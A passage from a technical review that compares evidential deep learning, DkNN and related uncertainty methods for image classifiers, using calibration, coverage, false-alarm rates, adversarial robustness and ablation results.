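Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki therefore used reliability diagrams to compare six versions of EDL. All six used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, which they pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for 30 epochs. They repeated each experiment ten times on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, DermaMNIST (skin images in seven classes) and APTOS (photographs of retinas in five classes). Five versions used squared error, and the sixth used the averaged logarithmic loss with a penalty on total evidence.

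| Dataset | Versions with the best calibration | Version with the clearest problem |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Squared error with KL penalty and softplus, with or without the added 1 | Exponential evidence, far from the diagonal |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared error with KL penalty and softplus, without the added 1 | Exponential evidence, overconfident |
| DermaMNIST | Exponential evidence | Averaged logarithmic loss, with the most high-confidence errors |
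| APTOS | No clear winner | Averaged logarithmic loss, overconfident in some runs |

On CIFAR-100, 18.2% of the exponential version's wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, compared with 5.3% for the best version. On DermaMNIST, the exponential version had the lowest percentage. The six versions therefore ranked differently depending on the dataset, even though most had similar accuracy on each one.

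The problems that Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki describe are mostly overconfidence, which makes a fixed confidence threshold flag too few inputs. The earlier calculation instead predicted heavy underconfidence for EDL's original penalty at full weight. The difference may be partly because Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki favour a gentler penalty, whose weight rises throughout training and is divided by the number of classes. Their results are good evidence that EDL isn't generally underconfident, but they don't rule out underconfidence at the original settings.

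They did find clear underconfidence in a method without evidential training. They trained up to 50 softmax networks and fitted a Dirichlet distribution to the networks' predictions for each image. Fitting by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed predictions as probable as possible, gave underconfident results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Matching the mean and variance of the predictions instead gave better-calibrated results on CIFAR-100. The fitting method alone can therefore make a classifier look too cautious.

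### Coverage on skin images

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki also measured how many images each method could accept at a target error rate of 10%. They compared two versions of EDL with an ensemble of 50 softmax networks, whose outputs they represented by a Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and variance. They set the threshold on a calibration set and applied it to 1,002 DermaMNIST test images. The false-alarm rates can be calculated from their published accuracies and image counts.

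| Method | Accuracy on all images | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted images | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL, averaged logarithmic loss | 76.0% | 63% | 91.3% | 183 | 185 | 24% |
| EDL, exponential evidence | 75.1% | 56% | 91.4% | 242 | 201 | 32% |
| 50 softmax networks | 79.7% | 70% | 89.9% | 169 | 132 | 21% |

Both EDL networks flagged more correct answers than the ensemble did, partly because their thresholds turned out stricter than intended. Their error rates on accepted images were below 9%, while the ensemble's was just over 10%. The ensemble also made fewer errors before any flagging, and it needed 50 networks instead of one.

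A fairer comparison is with a single softmax network. When Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki scored 50 softmax networks separately on a medical dataset, coverage at a 10% error rate ranged from 56.4% to 69.3%. These percentages match whole numbers of images in a test set of 1,002, so the dataset was almost certainly DermaMNIST. EDL with the averaged logarithmic loss falls inside the softmax range, and EDL with exponential evidence falls just below it. The softmax networks differed only in their random starting points, yet their coverage varied by 13 percentage points, so one run of each EDL version isn't enough to show that EDL flags more inputs than softmax.

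The DermaMNIST flags were also much easier to justify than DkNN's flags on MNIST, because the networks made more mistakes. Flagging is better overall than acting on every answer once L/c exceeds about 2.0 for the averaged logarithmic loss, 2.2 for exponential evidence and 2.3 for the ensemble. All three thresholds flag too many inputs when a mistake is less than twice as bad as a flag, so this problem isn't specific to EDL.

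EDL might have performed better with a different score. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki flagged images by the total variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which is also the variance part of EDL's squared-error loss. With ten classes, evidence of 40 for one class gives a variance of 0.006. Evidence of 400 for each of two classes gives only 0.0006, although the evidence doesn't favour either class. A variance threshold would therefore flag the clear input before the ambiguous one. A threshold on expected probability would flag the ambiguous input first, and might produce fewer false alarms from the same network.

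### Benchmarks that cover every threshold

Hofman and colleagues compared EDL with softmax on much larger test sets. They trained each method three times, using ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each method, they flagged the most uncertain images first and raised the share flagged from none to almost all. They reported the area under the curve of accuracy on accepted images against the share flagged, which is the average of that accuracy over all flag rates.

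| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.997 |
| EDL | 0.907 | 0.987 |

EDL had the lowest area of these four methods on both datasets. It scored 0.020 below softmax on ImageNet and 0.006 below on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 gap is less certain because EDL's results there varied by about 0.003 between runs. Hofman and colleagues conclude that the single softmax network is highly competitive and that the evidential methods consistently do worse.

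The area depends on both a network's accuracy and how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. A classifier that is right on 80% of inputs and ranks them perfectly has an area of 0.98, the same as one that is right on 98% of inputs and ranks them at random. EDL's lower area could therefore come from more mistakes, a worse ranking or both.

Ranking alone can noticeably change the area. Temperature scaling never changes which class a network predicts, but the temperature-scaled version had an area of 0.914 on ImageNet, 0.013 below plain softmax, a gap more than half the size of EDL's.

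Another part of the benchmark suggests that EDL sometimes has trouble learning. It tests active learning, in which the network repeatedly chooses the examples that people should label next. On a dataset of handwritten capital letters in 26 classes, EDL's accuracy averaged 17.7% as the labelled set grew from 1,000 to 11,000 examples. An ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples averaged 93.4%. On CIFAR-10, EDL averaged 62.2% and the ordinary network 79.4%. EDL's choice of examples may have contributed, but the gap on the letters is so large that the network had probably learned very little. A user would be right to flag most of that network's answers, and would need to train a better classifier rather than loosen the threshold.

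### What ranking measures leave out

Like AUROC, the areas depend only on the order of the scores, so they can't show whether EDL was underconfident or overconfident, or whether its users would flag too many inputs.

Suppose a classifier gives six answers, four right and two wrong, and someone then squares every confidence.

| Answer | Original confidence | Squared confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99 | 0.98 |
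| Right | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Right | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Right | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.25 |

There are eight ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in seven of them, so the AUROC for detecting errors is 7/8 (0.875) before and after squaring the confidences. The accuracy-coverage curve doesn't change either. But a threshold of 0.85 flags one of the four right answers before squaring and two afterwards, so the false-alarm rate doubles from 25% to 50%. The threshold flags both wrong answers in either case.

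Ranking measures are relevant to whether EDL flags more correct answers than softmax after the user has adjusted both thresholds. Hofman and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that EDL does so on ImageNet.

Even then, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve is a poor measure for decisions in which mistakes do little harm. A user making such decisions should flag few inputs, so only the part of the curve near full coverage matters, but the area gives a flag rate of 95% as much weight as one of 5%. Because the curves can cross, EDL could have a lower area than softmax and still perform just as well at the flag rates this user would choose.

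The most useful missing number is the false-alarm rate at a threshold that a user would apply. Papernot and McDaniel set no threshold in their reliability diagrams, Sensoy and colleagues reported accuracy without coverage, and Hofman and colleagues averaged over every flag rate. The rates for MNIST and DermaMNIST above were calculated from other published figures, each at a single operating point. Anyone with the trained networks from the ImageNet benchmark could measure EDL's rate without further training. They would set EDL's threshold on calibration data, count the correct answers it flags on the test images, and compare that count with the count for softmax at a threshold that lets through the same number of errors.

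## Experiments on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

When the network makes few mistakes, most flags on ordinary test images are false alarms. A method that flags inputs readily can make up for these false alarms on unfamiliar inputs. If a network trained only on digits receives a letter, any answer it gives is wrong, so flagging the letter saves L − c.

### Credibility on unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel tested their MNIST network on images from NotMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in computer fonts, and their SVHN network on images of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. They also rotated the digits in the MNIST and SVHN test sets by 45 degrees, because networks trained on upright images usually do badly on rotated ones.

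| Network trained on | Test images | Mean DkNN credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated MNIST digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 objects and animals | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated SVHN digits | 18% | 33% |

Papernot and McDaniel concluded that credibility is better calibrated than softmax confidence on such inputs. Credibility is lower than softmax confidence on them, but it is also lower on ordinary images. The two scores therefore need different thresholds, and a fair test would compare how many letters each one flags at the same false-alarm rate.

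The averages aren't enough to decide that. With ten classes, the top softmax value is never below 0.1, so if the average is 0.33, at most 33% of the letters can have a confidence of 0.8 or more. An average credibility of 0.06 allows up to 60% of the letters to have a credibility of 0.1 or more. The true shares may be far smaller, but given these averages, softmax with a threshold of 0.8 could catch more letters than DkNN with a threshold of 0.1, and it might also raise fewer false alarms.

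The rotated digits still have correct labels, so they need separate treatment. If a network classifies half of them correctly, flagging them all is worthwhile only when L/c is above 2.

We can estimate how many letters a system must receive before flagging inputs with DkNN is worthwhile. In the replication, a threshold of 0.1 flagged about 710 right answers among 9,250 ordinary images. Suppose that each flag adds 1 to the total loss and each unflagged error adds 2, so that flagging a wrong answer saves 1. DkNN made only 108 mistakes on the ordinary images, so even if it flagged all of them, it would also have to flag at least 602 letters to do as well as never flagging. Letters would then make up at least 6% of all inputs. If each unflagged error adds 10 instead, flagging a wrong answer saves 9, and 79 such flags offset the false alarms.

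### EDL on letters and held-out classes

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* also used NotMNIST to test a network trained on MNIST. In a second test, Sensoy and colleagues trained a network on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer). This test is probably harder, because a cat looks more like a dog, one of the training classes, than a letter looks like most digits.

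They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the expected probabilities and plotted the share of OOD images at or below each entropy value. Ideally, every image would have the maximum entropy, which means equal probabilities for all classes. On both tests, EDL came closer to this than softmax, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian neural networks, which treat a network's internal settings as uncertain.

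But the plots include only OOD images. A network that gave every class the same probability on every input would have a perfect curve, even though any entropy threshold would flag all of its answers or none. The collapsed CIFAR-100 network in Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki's experiment came close to doing this. EDL's penalty can also raise the entropy of ordinary images, so high entropy on letters is useful only if entropy on ordinary digits is clearly lower.

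Sensoy and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar inputs in one demonstration by gradually rotating an image of the digit 1 through 180 degrees. The softmax network misclassified it with high confidence, as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between about 110 and 130. EDL's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees, as intended, but a false-alarm rate can't be estimated from a single image.

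### Later comparisons

*Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) compared EDL with posterior networks and several later versions of EDL, including density-aware EDL. It reported coverage on both ordinary and OOD images, so the results show whether methods that reject more OOD images also reject more ordinary ones. Each result is averaged over ten runs.

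After training on MNIST, EDL let through 2.5% of the clothing images in FashionMNIST, 3.2% of the Japanese characters in KMNIST and 10.7% of the images in EMNIST, which extends MNIST to handwritten letters. After training on CIFAR-10, it let through 10.9% of SVHN images and 17.2% of CIFAR-100 images. Posterior networks let through more OOD images than EDL in all five of these experiments, though often by less than the variation between runs. In a sixth experiment, with flowers as the ordinary images and weeds as the OOD images, posterior networks let through 5.3% and EDL 8.9%.

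EDL therefore compares well with a method designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. But it flagged 3% to 7% of ordinary MNIST images, 33% to 37% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 36% of ordinary flower images. Posterior networks flagged similar shares, so these rates are not unique to EDL. The main comparison doesn't include a plain softmax network or deep ensemble, so it doesn't show whether EDL flags more ordinary images than those methods when each catches the same number of OOD images.

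The thresholds also seem to depend on which OOD images the test used. EDL's coverage of ordinary MNIST digits was 96.6% when the OOD images were clothing and 92.7% when they came from EMNIST. A user who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive can't tune the threshold to them.

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen and colleagues tried to improve EDL and related methods with the bootstrap, which trains several models on random resamples of the same data. They then trained one evidential network to reproduce how much those models' predictions varied. This network outperformed existing EDL methods on tasks such as OOD detection but needed more computation. The result suggests that some of EDL's mistakes about which inputs to flag come from relying on a single trained network, and that moving the threshold would not correct them.

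### DkNN under attack

The alterations that make an adversarial example fool a classifier are often too small for a person to notice.

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN against three standard attacks: the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Each cell of the table shows the share of attacked images classified correctly, first by the plain network and then by DkNN.

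| Dataset | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1%, 54.9% | 0.7%, 16.8% | 0.7%, 94.4% |
| SVHN | 9.3%, 28.6% | 4.7%, 17.9% | 4.7%, 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 12.3%, 22.3% | 6.5%, 13.6% | 3.0%, 74.5% |

DkNN was more accurate than the plain network in every case, but it still misclassified most images altered by the basic iterative attack. The paper therefore relies on credibility to identify the remaining errors. On GTSRB, credibility was below 0.5 for most attacked images, while softmax confidence in wrong answers was often above 0.9 under the fast gradient sign and basic iterative attacks.

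A threshold of 0.5 would work poorly on ordinary data, since by the calibration limit it could flag up to half of the images on average. Flagging an attacked image is not always right either. DkNN classified 94.4% of the Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST correctly, so flagging that whole group would be worse than acting on the answers unless L/c was above about 18. For the basic iterative attack on the same dataset, flagging the whole group is better once L/c is above 1.2.

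Papernot and McDaniel also tested DkNN against an attacker who knew the system used it. This attack changed DkNN's answer on 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images. They argued that many of the successfully attacked images had come to look ambiguous to people or to show the digit DkNN predicted, which would make some of the new answers reasonable.

Sitawarin and Wagner later found a much stronger attack on their MNIST replication of DkNN. They assumed the attacker had the training data and knew all of the system's settings. When each pixel could change by up to 20% of its range, their attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to 17.4%, while Papernot and McDaniel's attack left it at 88.9%. With a 30% limit, the stronger attack reduced accuracy to zero. A few of the altered digits might look like a different digit to a person, but Sitawarin and Wagner found that attacks with a limit on each pixel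 usually didn't noticeably change an image's meaning.

A credibility threshold of 0.1 flagged many of the adversarial examples, but 28% passed at the 20% limit and 43% passed at the 30% limit.

DkNN therefore made both kinds of mistake. This threshold would raise about 710 false alarms on clean images and let through about 4,000 wrong answers on attacked versions of the same images at the 30% limit. Even though it misses these attacks, the threshold still flags too many clean images when L/c is low, because the false alarms there outweigh the benefit of flagging. Raising the threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more right answers.

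An attacker can also raise credibility. Another version of the attack limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Under this attack, DkNN got only 0.6% of the images right, and the successful adversarial examples had an average credibility of 0.38. A threshold at that level could flag up to 38% of ordinary images on average and would still miss adversarial examples with higher credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner had not designed the attack to maximise credibility and thought simple adjustments might raise it further. Even so, they judged credibility a more robust way to detect adversarial examples than softmax confidence.

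### EDL under attack

Sensoy and colleagues tested EDL with the fast gradient sign method at a range of strengths. On MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout classified more of the attacked images correctly than any other method tested, but it was overconfident even when wrong. EDL got fewer right but had high entropy on its wrong answers, so a user could have flagged many of them. On the five CIFAR-10 classes, EDL's wrong answers again had higher entropy than those of the other methods. Sensoy and colleagues left out the deep ensemble because its training had included adversarial examples.

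Barker and colleagues found much weaker protection under a stronger attack. With MNIST as the ordinary data and FashionMNIST as the OOD data, EDL let through 52% of attacked images, compared with 2.5% of unaltered clothing images. The attacked images appear to be altered OOD images. In one example, EDL assigned more evidence to a clothing image as the attack grew stronger, until it treated the image as a digit. Flagging such an image is right whenever L exceeds c, so EDL should have flagged all the attacked images it let through.

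The same EDL networks flagged 3.4% of ordinary MNIST images. They probably classified most of these correctly, since EDL was 99.3% accurate in the original MNIST test. EDL can therefore flag too many clear digits while flagging too few attacked images of clothing. It fails on attacked images because it assigns too much evidence to the wrong inputs, and lowering the evidence on every input by the same proportion would not correct their ranking.

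### Conflict-aware EDL

Barker and colleagues introduced their own method, conflict-aware EDL (C-EDL), in June 2025. It uses an already trained EDL network without changing it. C-EDL makes several copies of each input, each slightly transformed in a way that should not change the correct label, and runs the network on each copy. If the copies produce conflicting evidence, C-EDL lowers the total evidence.

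It measures conflict in two ways. One is how much the Dirichlet parameter for each class varies between copies, relative to its average. The other is how strongly the network supports competing classes within the same copy. C-EDL combines these into a conflict score C, which is close to 0 when every copy gives the same strong support to one class and can rise to 1. It then averages each class's Dirichlet parameter over the copies and multiplies the average by

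exp(−δC)

where δ is a positive number that the developer chooses. More conflict or a larger δ gives a smaller total S and therefore a larger vacuity u.

The ten-class input with evidence of 40 for one class has an S of 50 and a u of 0.2. If conflict halves all the averaged parameters, S falls to 25 and u rises to 0.4, but the top expected probability stays at 0.82 because every parameter shrinks by the same proportion. The conflict adjustment can therefore change which inputs a user flags by total evidence or vacuity, but not which ones a user flags by applying Chow's rule to the expected probability. If there is no evidence and the adjustment halves the parameters, u becomes 2, so vacuity can no longer be read as a share of belief, which can't exceed 1.

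The second measure of conflict rises for ambiguous inputs of a familiar kind, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. C-EDL should therefore flag more ordinary images on hard datasets, and its published coverage is lower on those datasets.

| Ordinary data and OOD data | Clean coverage, EDL | Clean coverage, C-EDL | OOD coverage, EDL | OOD coverage, C-EDL | Attacked coverage, EDL | Attacked coverage, C-EDL |
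|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FashionMNIST | 96.6% | 94.2% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 52.2% | 15.5% |
| MNIST, KMNIST | 95.4% | 92.4% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| MNIST, EMNIST | 92.7% | 89.9% | 10.7% | 8.9% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 67.3% | 54.7% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 20.0% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 63.3% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 9.6% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| Oxford Flowers, Deep Weeds | 63.7% | 47.5% | 8.9% | 1.8% | 13.6% | 1.9% |

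C-EDL accepted fewer OOD and attacked images in every experiment. When Barker and colleagues strengthened the attack on the MNIST and FashionMNIST pair, EDL's coverage of attacked images rose to nearly 70%, while C-EDL's stayed below 20%. A better attack might still weaken C-EDL, since DkNN's resistance fell sharply once Sitawarin and Wagner designed a better attack for it.

### The cost in clean coverage

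C-EDL's coverage of clean inputs fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on MNIST, 10 to 13 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on the flowers. Barker and colleagues call the loss marginal, which is fair only for MNIST.

Most of C-EDL's extra flags on ordinary images were false alarms. The published accuracies tend to rise as coverage falls, so they appear to be measured only on the images each method accepted. If so, for every 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images in the SVHN experiment, C-EDL flagged about 110 more right answers than EDL and prevented about 17 more errors. Counting ordinary images alone, the extra flags are worthwhile only when L/c is above about 7.6. On the flowers, C-EDL flagged about 157 more right answers per 1,000 images and prevented about 4 more errors, which raises the break-even ratio to roughly 37.

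When L/c is low, it takes many OOD images to make up for C-EDL's extra flags on ordinary ones. Suppose again that a flag adds 1 to the total loss and an error adds 2. On 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, C-EDL's extra flags then raise the total loss by about 93. On 1,000 OOD images from SVHN, C-EDL catches about 62 more than EDL, which lowers the loss by about 62. C-EDL therefore has a lower total loss than EDL only if the system receives at least 1.5 OOD images for every ordinary one. If the unfamiliar images are attacked ones instead, one for every two ordinary images is enough.

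Averaging the evidence over the transformed copies without the conflict adjustment kept much of the protection and rejected fewer clean inputs. In Barker and colleagues' SVHN experiment, this version had coverage of 60.5% on clean inputs, 6.6% on OOD inputs and 2.4% on attacked inputs. Adding the adjustment lowered these figures by 5.8, 1.9 and 1.1 points. Keeping the adjustment but replacing the transformed copies with Monte Carlo dropout runs gave worse results on all three, with coverage of 47.0%, 6.7% and 9.4%.

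Some of the other EDL variants lost even less coverage of ordinary images. In the SVHN experiment, smoothed EDL, which also adjusts predictions after training, accepted 65.6% of ordinary images and only 3.3% of attacked ones, but its OOD coverage was 10.4%, hardly better than EDL's. On the flowers, relaxed EDL, which loosens some of the original method's fixed settings, accepted 64.8% of ordinary images, slightly more than EDL. It accepted 2.3% of the weeds and 1.3% of attacked images, about the same as C-EDL, which accepted only 47.5% of ordinary flowers.

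## Experiments that change one part of the method

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method and keeps the rest the same, so researchers can attribute any change in the results to that part. Conflict-aware EDL adds a step after training, whereas most of the experiments below change how the network produces evidence or the loss used to train it. Few of them report how many inputs the method flags, so the effect on flagging has to be inferred from the reported evidence, calibration and accuracy.

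### The prior weight

Subjective logic does not require the prior weight to equal the number of classes, K. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, replaced the 1 that EDL adds to each class's evidence with an adjustable number w:

- α_k = e_k + w
- u = wK / S
- expected probability of class k = (e_k + w) / (total evidence + wK)

The prior weight is now wK, and w = 1 gives the original method. In the paper's example, there are 100 classes, one with evidence of 100 and the rest with none. The original method gives that one class a probability of only about 0.5, while w = 0.1 would give it 0.91.

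The next table reworks the earlier 1,000-class example, in which one class has evidence of 890.

| w | Prior weight | S | Expected probability | Vacuity u | Chow's rule flags when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,890 | 0.47 | 0.53 | L/c is above 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 990 | 0.90 | 0.10 | L/c is above 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 900 | 0.99 | 0.01 | L/c is above 90 |

The evidence is the same in every row. If a mistake is five times as bad as a flag, a user who treats the expected probability as the true probability flags this input at w = 1 and accepts it at the smaller values. The extra caution at w = 1 therefore comes entirely from a default setting.

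Changing w after training cannot alter how inputs rank by vacuity, because u still depends only on the total evidence, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. It can, however, change how inputs rank by expected probability. In the earlier comparison, the second input had evidence of 3,000 for one class and 300 for another. At w = 1 it looks safer than the first input, with an expected probability of 0.70 against 0.47. At w = 0.1 the first input looks safer, with 0.90 against 0.88, as in the ten-class case.

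The drawback of a very small w is that even a little evidence can produce a high probability. If an unfamiliar image produces evidence of 1 for one class out of ten and none for the others, its top probability is 0.18 at w = 1 and 0.55 at w = 0.1. At w = 0 it is 1, because only the proportions of the evidence then matter.

Training can also make up for a large number of classes, so a large K does not by itself lead to excess flags, at least when nothing in the loss holds the evidence down. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* includes a network that restores damaged photographs of faces by choosing among 1,024 stored codes for each part of the picture. Without the KL penalty, its vacuity stayed between 0.0015 and 0.005, which means an S of at least 200,000, and the network was confident even in its wrong choices.

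### The variance part and the KL penalty

Chen and colleagues also trained EDL without the variance part of its loss, which leaves the squared error of the expected probabilities:

Σ (y_k − p̂_k)²

They argue that the variance part encourages overconfidence because it keeps rewarding more evidence for the right class. If so, removing it would make the network more cautious, so the variance part is unlikely to cause the excess flags. They also suspected that the KL penalty does harm, because it pushes evidence for every wrong class towards zero, even when the input resembles one of those classes, as a badly written 3 can resemble an 8.

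The experiments on these changes used CIFAR-10 and VGG16, a 16-layer image network, and the results are averages over five runs. The last two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 when a score ranks every pair correctly. Like AUROC, it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

| Version of EDL | Accuracy | Ordinary against OOD images | Right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
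| Original | 88.5% | 82.3 | 98.7 |
| w adjusted | 89.3% | 83.8 | 98.9 |
| No variance part | 88.3% | 82.4 | 98.7 |
| No KL penalty | 90.2% | 84.5 | 98.8 |
| w adjusted, no variance part | 90.1% | 83.7 | 99.0 |
| All three changes | 90.1% | 85.5 | 98.8 |

Dropping the KL penalty gave the largest gain of any single change. Adjusting the prior weight w improved OOD detection by 1.4 points with the penalty but made no difference without it (84.5 before and after), so the default weight seems to reduce OOD detection mainly when combined with the penalty. The OOD results are averages over six datasets and typically varied by 1 to 1.5 points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

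The penalty had a much larger effect on the amount of evidence.

| Average evidence | With the KL penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct class | 283 | 1,123 |
| Ordinary images, all other classes | 1.7 | 49 |
| OOD images | 29 | 471 |

At these averages, the network with the penalty gives an ordinary image a vacuity (u) of 0.03 and an OOD image 0.26. Without the penalty, the values are 0.008 and 0.02. Flagging inputs with u above 0.1 would therefore catch the typical OOD image with the penalty but miss it without. Removing the penalty and keeping the same threshold could change the problem from flagging too many inputs to flagging too few.

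These averages don't show that EDL finds hardly any evidence for some ordinary images. Chen and colleagues plotted the uncertainty of all the CIFAR-10 test images, and EDL gave a substantial number of them nearly the highest possible uncertainty. This still happened after they adjusted w and removed the variance part, but removing the penalty as well largely fixed it. This is the most direct evidence that the penalty causes excess uncertainty on familiar images.

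The experiment does not show how many of the resulting flags would be false alarms. The plots rescale each method's scores to its own range and do not separate images that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong. In the ablation table, removing the penalty hardly changed how well the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones. However, that measure has little room to change, because random scores would get about 88 to 90 with a network this accurate.

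The calibration errors also suggest that the penalty is not the only cause of the problem. The error was 11.6% for the original EDL and 3.5% for the version that adjusted w and removed the variance part but kept the penalty. Removing the penalty as well raised the error slightly, to 5.7%. A softmax network with temperature scaling had an error of 1.1%. These figures do not show whether the original EDL was overconfident or underconfident.

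Accuracy also depends on the schedule for the penalty's weight. When Chen and colleagues kept the weight constant from the first epoch, accuracy stayed near 90% for weights up to 0.1, then fell to 75% at a weight of 1 and 33% at 5. The original schedule, which raises the weight gradually to 1, gave 88.5%.

Two studies give reasons to keep some penalty. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the test images, the version that kept the penalty but made the other two changes was usually more accurate, and better at telling noisy images from clean ones, than the version that also removed the penalty. At a medium noise level, it classified 45.7% of the images correctly, compared with 44.2% without the penalty. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* found a similar benefit under the fast gradient sign attack on CIFAR-100. As the attack grew stronger and accuracy fell,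 vacuity rose with the penalty but stayed low without it. However, a strong penalty also reduced accuracy.

### From logits to evidence

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* calls high uncertainty near class boundaries and far from the training data an "intentional design choice" of the original EDL that helps prevent overconfident errors. On this view, some extra flags follow from the method's purpose. The paper instead criticizes EDL for letting training examples get stuck with no evidence, where the gradient vanishes.

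Its remedy has two parts. A new activation function combines the exponential function's behaviour on negative logits with steady growth on positive ones:

e = z + 1 if the logit z is above 0, and e = exp(z) otherwise

An extra loss term then applies when the labelled class has a negative logit, z_y:

−u × z_y if z_y is below 0, and 0 otherwise

The term's weight is the vacuity u, so the term pushes an example with no evidence towards its labelled class at full strength, and more weakly as evidence accumulates.

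The table shows test accuracy with three older activation functions, averaged over three runs. The extra term is used only in the columns that mention it. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | ReLU | Softplus | Softplus, extra term | Exponential | Exponential, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.5% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5% | 75.6% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
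| Tiny-ImageNet | 33.1% | 90.3% | 90.6% | 90.0% | 90.6% |

Replacing ReLU accounts for nearly all the improvement. The new activation function performed about as well as softplus and the exponential function. ReLU does not always fail this badly. Chen and colleagues' simplified EDL reached 83.6% accuracy with it on CIFAR-10, although accuracy varied by 6 percentage points between runs.

If a user accepts the most confident 80% of answers on the CIFAR-100 test images and flags the rest, the network with exponential evidence is right on 86.2% of the accepted images, or 86.3% with the extra term. In both cases, the network got about 7% of the test images right but flagged them, and got about 13% wrong and flagged them. Flagging these images is better than acting on every answer once L/c is above about 1.5. The extra term hardly changes this trade-off at an ordinary penalty.

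The extra term makes a large difference when the penalty is strong. With a penalty weight of 1 on CIFAR-100, ordinary EDL fell to 34.3% accuracy and gave many images nearly equal class probabilities, while the repaired version kept an accuracy of about 70%. But the repaired version's calibration error was 26.4%, and the paper reports that both versions became more underconfident as the penalty grew.

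If confidence was too low in every bin, it averaged about 44%. At L/c = 3, Chow's cut-off is 0.67, so a user should accept an answer with a 70% chance of being right but would flag one with a reported confidence of 0.44. In this experiment, EDL therefore flags too many inputs when mistakes do little harm, provided the user applies the cut-off to its probabilities without correcting them. The repair did not remove the underconfidence, so stalled learning cannot be its only cause.

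### Distance from the training data

EDL's loss does not require evidence to fall as inputs get further from the training data. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) shows this on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. Both softmax and EDL were uncertain mainly along the boundary between the crescents and gave low uncertainty to OOD points elsewhere. This weakness makes EDL flag too few unfamiliar inputs, rather than too many ordinary ones.

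Density-aware EDL multiplies the logits by a score s(x) between 0 and 1 before computing the Dirichlet parameters:

α_k = exp(s(x) × z_k)

To obtain s(x), the method fits one bell-shaped distribution per class to the training images' internal representations and computes the logarithm of the combined density at the new input. It then rescales this value so that the training image with the lowest density gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1, and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

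With logits of 5, 1 and 0, the top expected probability is 0.98 at s = 1, 0.82 at s = 0.5 and one third at s = 0. Chow's rule would flag these outputs when L/c is above 41, 5.6 and 1.5, respectively. Scaling never raises the top probability, so at a fixed probability threshold it flags every input that the same unscaled logits would flag, and possibly more.

Some of the additions will fall on ordinary inputs. The training image in the sparsest region has s = 0 by construction, so it gets equal class probabilities even if its logits clearly favour one class. A familiar but unusual test image in the same region would also get equal probabilities. The scale depends on only two training images, so one extreme outlier at the sparse end would raise s for nearly everything else and weaken the protection against OOD inputs.

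Yoon and Kim's density-aware EDL also removes the added 1, for a reason similar to Chen and colleagues', and uses exponential evidence, so the expected probabilities during training are the same as softmax's. They report better OOD detection, calibration and accuracy than earlier methods. Because the method changes the formula, the activation function and the treatment of distance together, its overall results do not show how much of the improvement comes from distance.

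### A more flexible distribution

Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, question the use of the Dirichlet distribution. An ordinary Dirichlet distribution with every parameter above 1 has a single peak. For a handwritten digit that must be either a 4 or a 9, it can put that peak midway between the two classes, but it can't have a separate peak near each class.

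Flexible EDL mixes several Dirichlet distributions. Besides the parameters α, the network outputs a positive number g and a list of weights q₁, …, q_K that add up to 1:

q₁ × Dir(α with g added to α₁) + … + q_K × Dir(α with g added to α_K)

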